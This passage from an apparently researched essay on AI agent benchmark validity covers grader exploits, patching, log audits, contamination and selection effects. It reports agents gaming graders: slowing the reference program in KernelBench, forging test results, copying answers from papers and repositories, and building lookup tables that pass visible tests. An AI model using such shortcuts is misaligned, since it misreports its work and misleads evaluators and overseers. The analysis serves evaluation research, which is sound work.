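BenchJack also misses exploits that other methods find. Zheng and colleagues collected recorded runs from three benchmarks and had people identify the sequences of flaws that agents had exploited. With the same tasks and underlying model, BenchJack found 23% to 94% of these sequences, depending on the benchmark, while BenchShield, the team's own tool, found 77% to 100%.

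Whether a patch works also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Zeng and colleagues also repaired 53 tasks from KernelBench, the graphics-chip benchmark. Opus 5 then failed to exploit any of them, even when the team described known exploits to it. When it could read the grader's code, it exploited 89% of them. The first result alone would have made the benchmark look secure.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how reading the grader's code helps an attacker. KernelBench computes speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. An attacker that had read the grader slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and recorded a speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no attacker found this exploit.

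Finding no exploit in a few attempts also doesn't rule one out. If an attacker finds a certain exploit in one attempt out of five on average, three independent attempts will all miss it about 51% of the time (0.8³).

### Repairs that reject honest work

A grader that fails every agent has a hack rate of zero, so a low hack rate means little unless someone also checks that honest solutions still pass. Wang and colleagues describe no such check in their repair loop, and some of their repairs look harmful. For OSWorld tasks in which the grader takes the expected answer from the agent's own machine, the repair sets the score to zero, so neither cheating nor honest agents can pass.

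In MLE-bench, the repaired grader awards a gold medal only for a score strictly above the threshold. The paper lists this among the repairs that worked because it blocked the exploit in one competition, where the exploit earned a perfect score of 1.0 and the threshold was also 1.0. An honest agent with a perfect score would now miss gold there too.

Zhong and colleagues' method for patching KernelBench blocked every attack in their tests, but the final version also rejected every honest solution. The patches had disabled the standard way of submitting a custom program, and the researchers missed this because they had checked each patch only against a reference solution that didn't use it. After they had a model relax two of the defenses, honest solutions passed 92% to 98% of the time, and the attacks still failed. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a model attempted the task after every patch to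 check that it was still solvable, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

Stronger checks can prevent most of this damage. Zeng and colleagues review each patch, rerun known honest solutions, and have a model solve the task from scratch. Opus 5 could still honestly solve 98% of the Terminal-Bench tasks repaired with these checks, compared with 74% of those repaired without them.

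A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Zhong and colleagues point out that, from inside the container, the result looks exactly like ordinary deletion. So no patch to the grader can distinguish the two. More often, the evidence exists but the grader doesn't check it. Yao and colleagues found undeserved passes by running extra tests, and protecting the test report from forgery would not have caught those passes.

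### What exploits say about published scores

Wang and colleagues want builders to make benchmarks secure from the start by keeping grading separate and trying to break each benchmark before releasing it. In an interview with Buntz, Hao Wang compared this to ordinary software development, which traditionally had an explicit stage for system design. He said many agent benchmarks skip such stages entirely.

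In *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*, hrbrmstr (2026) wrote that the April demonstration showed that benchmark scores measure "well, nothing". The argument in harryfloyd's essay *Ten Lines of Code Scored 100%. One Agent Broke Eight Benchmarks* is more careful. Separate containers and hidden tests can close individual holes, harryfloyd argues, but the same flaws recur across benchmarks because all of them assume that the agent is trying in good faith, and no patch can fix that assumption. The essay recommends relying on outcomes that the agent can't tamper with, such as whether somebody later reverts its code change.

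harryfloyd is right that the flaws have a common cause, and the poor results of patching without separation support this. But the experiments also show that a grader can do without much of the assumption of good faith. Separation and patching together cut Opus 5's success rate without help from 87% to 18% of tasks, even though it was trying to cheat. hrbrmstr's conclusion doesn't follow at all, because a score can be accurate on a benchmark with a hack rate of 100% if the agent never cheats.

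To see this, suppose an agent can honestly solve a share p of the tasks, and it uses a working exploit on a share u of the tasks that it would otherwise fail. Then

score = p + (1 − p)u

If p is 70% and u is 10%, the exploit adds three points, and if u is zero, it adds nothing. The hack rate limits how large u can be but doesn't determine its value.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. They do cite several cases of models cheating without being told to. Zheng and colleagues describe runs on a flawed task in which the agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's data referred to the same customer or organization. In one run, it built a program that did this from the data. In another, it found the hidden answers in a public code repository and copied them. Both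 runs received full marks.

Hack rates are also much lower when the attacker has only the information a tested agent would normally have. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without access to the grader's code. The models succeeded on 16% of the tasks, and on 15% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures are uncertain because Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhong's, report the same number of successful attacks by the same models but count the affected tasks differently, and get 22% overall and 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both sets of rates are well below BenchJack's, and they still come from models that were told to cheat.

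The exploits that models use on their own may also differ from the ones that auditors build. BenchJack beat SWE-bench Pro by forging test results. In the recorded runs that Luo and colleagues examined, one shortcut stood out: reading the reference solution in the project's version history. None of the repairs that Wang and colleagues list for SWE-bench Pro removes that history, so a benchmark could have a low hack rate when tested by one auditor while models keep using an exploit that the auditor never needed.

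## How much shortcuts inflate scores in recorded runs

Researchers read the logs of agents' runs to find out how often agents use a benchmark's flaws and get credit for it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. This covers the instructions and tools the agent received, every step it took, what it submitted and how the grader scored it.

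There are far too many logs for people to read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by Princeton researchers, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Those runs produced about 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of logs. Researchers therefore usually have a language model search the logs for suspicious behavior, then check some or all of what it finds by hand.

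### HackDetect

Shao and colleagues developed HackDetect, a procedure for identifying misleading scores in recorded runs. It treats a score as misleading only if the records show that the agent was exposed to a shortcut, used it and received credit as a result.

Exposure means that the benchmark gave the agent information or control it wasn't supposed to have. To establish this, the auditor needs the benchmark's specification, which states what the task should test, what the agent may use and what should stay hidden. Use means that the agent took advantage of the exposure. Showing this requires the log of the agent's actions and the work it submitted. Credit means that the grader rewarded the affected work, and showing this requires the grader's record.

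A program first picks out suspicious moments in the log. A language model then judges them one at a time. It can open the saved files but can't run commands or change the score. Finally, the program checks that every event, file and line the model cited exists.

Two tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, show why the links have to be considered separately. One asks the agent to search for the shortest fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any 16 numbers. The agent submitted a published sequence of 60 comparisons without searching and got full marks, so all three links hold. The other asks for a fast program that combines database tables, and the expected results were in a folder the agent could read. The agent wrote a genuine program and never used them, so this flaw in the task didn't affect the score.

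A score can mislead even when the agent does not exploit a flaw in the benchmark, as with the empty replies in τ-bench. On one task in WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary, but the grader gave the empty submission a perfect score. HackDetect counts such cases too, but records that the agent did not exploit the flaw.

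### What the audit found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. The two highest rates they report are almost identical but mean different things.

In Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research problems, 494 of 960 runs passed, and 331 of those 494 (67.0%) had a misleading score. In most of the 331, the agent had found the paper that the problem came from and copied the solution. The figure for AutoLab is 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but it counts every task on which a shortcut was available, including the database task where the agent ignored it. It is therefore closer to a hack rate than to a measure of inflation.

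Among the other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified had the highest rate, at 21.7% of 106 runs. The team had selected those runs because they already looked suspicious. It chose the runs from SWE-bench Pro (10.8%) and Terminal-Bench (7.7%) the same way, so none of the three rates shows how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks. Five sets of runs contained no positive cases, but four of them came from the team's internal benchmarks.

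Whether copying from a paper is a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Frontier Science is meant to test whether an agent can work out an answer independently, and a copied solution doesn't show that it can. But a company that wants an agent to find known results in the literature might consider the same run a success.

The figures also depend on the judge, which by default was GPT-5.5, one of the two models that produced the Frontier Science runs. To check the judge, the researchers labeled 53 of those runs by hand and found copying in 38. The judge flagged 31 runs, 29 of them correctly, so its precision was 94%, but it caught only 76% of the copying cases. If it made errors at the same rate across all 494 runs, the true share would be about 82% (67% × 38/31). This correction is rough because the sample is small and the team used different judge settings in different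 parts of the audit. Still, it suggests that the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, at least on this benchmark.

### How much a shortcut adds

To measure inflation, Shao and colleagues define

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

for the same task, with scores running from 0 to 1. The judge doesn't estimate G. The team calculates it only when there is a reasonable comparison score, for example from a rerun after the flaw was repaired. They had such a score in five cases, and G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

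| Benchmark | What raised the score | Source of the comparison | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | Regrading with a check that the submission is valid | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading software | Scores reported by the benchmark's builders | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Hidden answers inferred from repeated feedback | Scores reported by the benchmark's builders | 0.835 |
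| MLS-Bench | Data listed in an order that gave away the answer | The same method without the giveaway order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Solutions copied from papers | Runs on the same tasks that didn't copy | 0.447 |

Averaging these five cases would not give a reliable figure for benchmarks in general, because they are not a random sample. In each case, somebody had found a serious failure and had a second score to compare. Researchers constructed the MLS-Bench case as a test, and the EdgeBench builders found theirs while developing the benchmark. The Frontier Science comparison is also weaker evidence than fixing the problem and rerunning the benchmark would provide. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how persistently the agent searched.

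G also describes only the affected tasks. If a shortcut turns a failure into a pass on one task out of 500, G is 1.00 for that task, but the benchmark score rises by 0.2 percentage points. The effect on a published score depends on G and on how often agents use the shortcut.

### How often agents use shortcuts

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published an overview of cheating in logs from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI had several language models review each log for cheating and rate their confidence, and people then confirmed every successful case. Agents passed by cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in about 0.3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, because agents could knock a server offline by overloading it instead of using the intended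 security hole. These rates are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

The SWE-bench Verified figure is an average over five models, which hides differences between them. Each model attempted 498 tasks once. According to CAISI, o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem, and o3 passed two after looking up a newer version of the code. CAISI found no such passes by the other three models.

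Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves success, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents sometimes edited the tests, but the grader then restored them. An audit that counted suspicious actions without checking whether they earned credit would have greatly overstated how much shortcuts inflated scores.

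Internet access can make a larger difference. NIST's *Background* to the study says Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect 1,634 logs from three of their benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the reference answer in the published dataset or in a paper. They also found that one of the harnesses supplied with τ-bench included real benchmark tasks among the worked examples it gave the model. They had already paid for those runs, but discarded the results.

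How often a model tries to game its scoring can vary widely between benchmarks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the harness was different.

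Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several prompt wordings on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase may be due to chance.

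These rates apply to particular models and will go out of date. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discussed a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in 2025 that a drop in obvious gaming would call for closer checks, because training a model against a cheating detector can teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses.

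### From logs to a corrected score

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that it used a shortcut in 20% of those passes, or 14 tasks. Subtracting all 14 would give a score of 56%, but the agent might have solved some of them without the shortcut. The evaluators therefore remove the shortcut and rerun the 14 tasks. If the agent solves half of them, the corrected score is 56 + 7 = 63%.

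In general, if S is the published score, h the share of passes that used a shortcut, and r the share of those tasks that the agent solves on a clean rerun, then

corrected score = S × (1 − h(1 − r))

Researchers can use logs to count the runs that passed with a shortcut, but they need a rerun to learn how many would have passed without one. In the Frontier Science audit, 494 of 960 runs passed (51%), and 331 of those passes were flagged. The corrected pass rate is 17% if none of the flagged runs would have passed honestly, and 51% if all of them would have. Most of the passes are therefore poor evidence of independent problem-solving, but the audit does not show how many of the problems the models could have solved.

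IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model from IQuestLab, is a rare case in which the developer reran a whole benchmark. The lab first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the model, the lab had used outdated copies of the test environment with a known flaw that let the model access later versions of each project's code, including the project developers' fix. The lab reran the benchmark in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, the figure now in its own description of the model, *IQuest Coder V1*.

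The 5.2-point difference equals 26 of the 500 tasks. If the hole explains all of it, at least 6% of the original passes depended on the shortcut, and the model may have used it on other tasks that it then solved without it in the rerun. Some of the difference could be chance, since an agent rarely passes exactly the same tasks twice. This hole is easy to close. Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the bug report and cuts off network access. The 5.2 points therefore belong to S − S\*, the part of the gap that repairs can remove.

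Without a clean rerun, a model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count shortcuts. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. The results differ so much partly because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a reliable measure of the model's ability.

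### Runs that score too low

Scores can also understate what agents can do. On the three benchmarks whose logs Kapoor and colleagues inspected, agents ran into at least one obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package they couldn't load. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since on two of the benchmarks even successful runs almost always contained at least one failed tool call.

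Benchmark scores can also understate what agents can do. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient, and it scored zero on those tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list other causes of low scores, including refusals that graders count as failures and a scoring bug in HCAST that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. From logs of τ-bench's airline tasks, they also concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated leading agents' pass^5 (success on all five attempts) by nearly 50%.

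Correcting only for shortcuts will therefore bias the score downward. In the example above, the agent failed 30 of the 100 tasks. Suppose the environment had blocked it on 14 of those, and it solves seven of them once the obstacles are removed. Correcting for both shortcuts and obstacles then gives 70%, the same as the published score, although 14 of the 100 results have changed, seven in each direction. Correcting only for shortcuts would have given 63%, which is less accurate than the published score.

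### What logs can and cannot attribute

A complete log is good evidence of whether an agent opened a hidden file, copied a published solution or submitted nothing. Reviewers can combine it with the grader's record to check whether the agent got credit for doing so. They don't need to establish what the model intended. NIST argues that using a loophole spoils a measurement when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was doing anything wrong.

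Some shortcuts look like good work. In one of Shao and colleagues' constructed tests, a benchmark ran a program as a warm-up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Storing results for reuse is standard programming practice, so a reviewer would have to know how the benchmark timed the program to see the problem. NIST found that its reviewing models detected shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solution to compare with.

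Searching the same logs in different ways also turns up different cases. METR checked one set of RE-Bench runs twice, first by looking for unusually high scores and then by having a model read the logs. The two searches found five cases of gaming in total, but only two appeared in both. METR concluded that its counts may be substantially too low.

Logs are least useful for detecting shortcuts that happened before the run began. In three of the hand-labeled Frontier Science runs, the model used no tools and appeared to answer from memory. HackDetect flagged none of them, and Shao and colleagues treat such cases as outside its scope. A model that learned a benchmark's solutions in training can give the right answer without opening a forbidden file, and its log may look the same as that of a model that solved the problem.

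## Seen answers and fitting to public tests

A benchmark score can be too high because the model saw the tasks or answers in training, which researchers call contamination. It can also be too high because developers try many models and harnesses on a public benchmark and release the combination that scores best. And an agent that can see some of the tests may write code that passes those tests and does little else. People often call all three problems overfitting, but they happen at different stages, and new tasks fix some of them better than others.

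### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it did appear in 4.1.

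OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the tests and the developers' fix, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. It could vary the instructions and write the first words of the model's answer. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. A second checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

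Given only a task ID, Gemini reproduced the fix for Django's username bug, including the change from `$` to `\Z` and the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the developers' exact condition, which also covers a missing password, even though the hint was only about the username.

The published example for Claude is weaker evidence that it had seen the answer. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, but the developers' fix deletes those lines. Claude had therefore mostly recalled the old code, which an agent sees during the task anyway.

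OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It didn't report how many tasks this affected or how much it raised scores. The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but the affected share could be lower, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing requirements, or higher, because memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks. A model that recalls a fix when persistently questioned by another model that already knows the answer might not recall it during a normal run.

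A model that has seen the answer to a task might have solved it anyway, as with the shortcuts in recorded runs. In tests by Dan and colleagues, a leading model copied the developers' fixes from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). The model had looked these answers up, but the same caution applies to remembered answers.

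A model may have seen an answer even if it can't recall it. According to the survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), models usually need repeated exposure to a text before they can reproduce it word for word. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. That suggests less contamination but doesn't rule it out.

### How much familiarity adds

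*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the inflation. The team first showed models SWE-bench Verified task descriptions piece by piece, without any code. Each model gave what the team considered clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

The higher figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which models can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time outside the benchmark.

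Chen and colleagues then disguised the code by renaming files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They translated the agent's commands back so that the real code still ran. They also reworded the task descriptions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

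| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

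The new names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered the scores of the three models tested by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, although it submitted the same patch both times.

Perhaps the disguise makes the code harder for anyone to follow, because names like `LedgerSuite` are less clear than names like `QuerySet`. The last row of the table is meant to rule this out, since the disguise had no measurable effect on tasks that the model couldn't have seen. But GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of those 110 tasks. If its score had dropped by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference small enough to be masked by random variation.

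Knowing a project well is also different from knowing the answer. An agent that knows Django well will be faster at real work on Django too, but that knowledge won't help a company whose code has never been public. The drop of 6 to 14 points reflects both kinds of knowledge, but only the agent's knowledge of the answers is a fault in the benchmark.

### Choosing the top scorer

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A simple model shows how this can happen without any cheating. Suppose that

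score = C + B

where C is the agent's capability and B is everything that helps or hurts it on this benchmark in particular, such as luck with the choice of tasks or a prompt that happens to suit them. A developer tests several versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest score. If C and B are independent and normally distributed across the versions, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_B, then the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from B is

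σ_B² / (σ_C² + σ_B²)

As an invented example, suppose the developer tests 20 versions, σ_C is 1 point and σ_B is 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 4.2 points above the average version. B accounts for 80% of that lead, or 3.3 points. Capability accounts for only 0.8 points, which is the lead to expect on new tasks of the same kind. The closer the versions are in capability, the more the choice depends on B.

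The same thing happens on leaderboards. In Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which a company privately tested 20 versions and published only the best, which raised its score by about 50 points without making the versions any better on average. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a platform of this kind before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were, so they can't apply a standard correction. (If the versions are nearly identical, picking the best of them adds little.)

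*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents' gains on visible benchmark tasks carry over to hidden ones. In one part of the study, coding agents acted as developers. Each had up to five rounds to improve a working agent's score on a sample of tasks from an existing benchmark, such as OSWorld or Terminal-Bench. The researchers then ran the best-scoring version on hidden tasks from the same benchmark. Over 25 runs, it beat the original agent by an average of 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 points on the hidden ones.

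The 1.8-point gain came from a single benchmark, BrowseComp, which tests web research. On the other four, the chosen versions scored an average of 1.8 points lower than the original agent on hidden tasks. On PinchBench, a set of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the categories of task it could see and used keywords to decide when to apply them. The agent's score rose 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones. One of the BrowseComp gains came from an ordinary repair. Among other changes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash restored required login details that its agent had stopped sending with its requests, and the score on hidden tasks rose from 18% to 46%.

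These losses are probably larger than those on a big public benchmark, because the visible samples had only 10 to 50 tasks and luck matters more in small samples. In 19 of the 25 runs, the winning version led the runner-up by at most one solved task. A 500-task benchmark is less noisy, but developers may compare many more than five versions on it.

### Fitting work to visible tests

SWE-bench keeps its grading tests hidden, so an agent can't fit its patch to them unless it remembers them. But many developers give agents tests and rely on them to decide when the work is done. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what can go wrong with this approach.

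SpecBench has 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. The researchers say the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification.

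In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a version that looked them up when tested. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the version with the higher visible score and discarded the genuine compiler.

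Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower on average. Among the worst runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

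Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which goes too far. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent with limited ability would show a gap even if it never tailored its work to the tests. When the team added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could do the work when the tests required it. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. On those tasks, the agents may have been unable to make the features work together.

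*AgentSWE* reports an even larger gap in another part of the study, where coding agents built complete agents from scratch for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. They saw a list of requirements and two example cases, and could submit their work on the examples up to ten times for feedback. The finished agents were then tested on six hidden cases. Of the 50 runs, 11 produced agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

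One of the 11, a database agent built by Qwen3.6, searched each request for phrases from the two example requests and ran prewritten queries when it found them. Its final score on the examples was 96 points. On five of the six hidden requests, it found none of those phrases and quit within a hundredth of a second.

The fall from 90 to 9.9 still overstates the effect of fitting. The hidden cases also test stated requirements that the examples leave out, and many of the finished agents crashed or ran out of time. Picking the 11 runs with the highest visible scores also favors lucky ones, for the reason given in the model above. A follow-up gives a fairer comparison. One model built agents for all ten jobs, with more time allowed per case, and they averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. Among the original 50 runs, though, the visible score was a poor guide to the hidden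 one. The 39 runs with lower visible scores averaged about 11.6 on the hidden cases, slightly more than the 11 with the highest.

Taking the examples away wouldn't help. When Wang, Qian and colleagues gave the coding agent no examples for the translation task, the agents it built scored zero. They averaged 34.3 with two examples and did no better with four.

### New tasks as a repair

If a task was written after a model finished training, the model can't have memorized the answer. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live therefore keep collecting recent bug reports, and LiveCodeBench does the same for programming puzzles. But a lower score on new tasks isn't enough to measure contamination. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 newer tasks, which come from a different collection and may be much harder. Disguising the code, which was supposed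 to remove the advantage of familiarity, accounted for only 11.2 points of the 29.5-point gap.

The drop in scores on SWE-bench Pro's private startup code is hard to interpret for the same reason. A better comparison uses new tasks that match the old ones in difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such matched controls and lists GSM1k, a set of new school math problems written to resemble the older public set GSM8k. Matching is much harder for software tasks, which differ in project size, the number of files to change and how clear the request is.

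Blocking access to published answers during the test is easier. Dan and colleagues did this for their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, but they note that agents can still remember the answers. The published fixes are all older than the models they tested, so memory may have contributed to Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4%.

Some teams now have experts write tasks from scratch. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers from the freelance network Toptal designed, built and checked every task, although the tasks are still based on open-source code. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) addresses fitting to visible tests by scoring each patch on both public tests and private tests that the agent can't reach, so anyone can see the gap between the two scores.

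Keeping a whole benchmark private protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that the company disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them. If Expert-SWE has faults like those in SWE-bench Pro, nobody outside OpenAI can find them. Ganhotra proposes that developers publish the results of their audits and leakage checks with every score, plus a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

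### How long the repair lasts

Contamination fits the bug explanation well. Leaked answers are a fault, the points they add belong to S − S\*, and new tasks fix the problem. But unlike a corrected test, new tasks lose their effect once they are public. OpenAI found little contamination in SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 that April, it noted next to the SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

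Picking the top-scoring version cancels the benefit of new tasks even faster, because nobody has to train on them. In the invented example, switching to new tasks removes the 3.3 points that B added to the winner's lead. Once the developer tests 20 versions on the new tasks and picks the best, the lead grows again by an expected 3.3 points. A hidden test set delays this only if developers seldom learn their scores on it. When scores on a new benchmark rise as quickly as they did on SWE-bench Pro, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise is due to capability.

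A supporter of the bug explanation can reply that this calls for regular maintenance, with new tasks for every important comparison. New tasks of the same kind would deal with the part of B that depends on particular tasks, but they would not remove the advantage developers gain by adapting their agents to that kind of task. An agent tuned to fix well-described bugs in Python libraries will also do well on new bugs of that kind. If it does worse on vague requests, the difference is part of S\* − R, the gap that the measurement explanation predicts.

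Zhao and colleagues describe a case of this with another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on a standard suite of over 900 C programs, and it passed them all. It passed 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, about half of which came from the same suite. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features, so it hadn't merely memorized the suite. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite checks only valid programs, so adding new valid programs to it would not have revealed the problem.

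## The construct validity critique

Like the C compiler suite, a test of intelligence or personality can leave out part of what it is meant to measure. Psychologists ran into this problem long ago and developed a theory in response, which critics of AI benchmarks have borrowed.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence a test needs before publication. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity. Two apply when there is an outcome to check scores against, either now or later. For example, an air force can check whether people who score well on a pilot test later learn to fly. A third applies when the test samples a known body of material, such as a list of words to spell.

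Construct validity applies to qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly and for which no single outcome settles who has more. Researchers therefore have to say what a good measure should correlate with and what it should be unrelated to, and then check. Successful predictions about very different kinds of behavior are stronger evidence than successful predictions about similar behavior. By that standard, high scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are weak evidence of general engineering ability, because the two benchmarks use nearly the same kind of task.

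The psychologist Samuel Messick later described two main threats to construct validity. A test can cover too little of the capability it is meant to measure, or other factors can affect its scores.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives examples that fit both threats. The AIME, a math competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Its coverage is therefore too narrow for a model's score to predict how the model does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses the point, and its score partly reflects formatting skill.

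### Bugs are validity problems too

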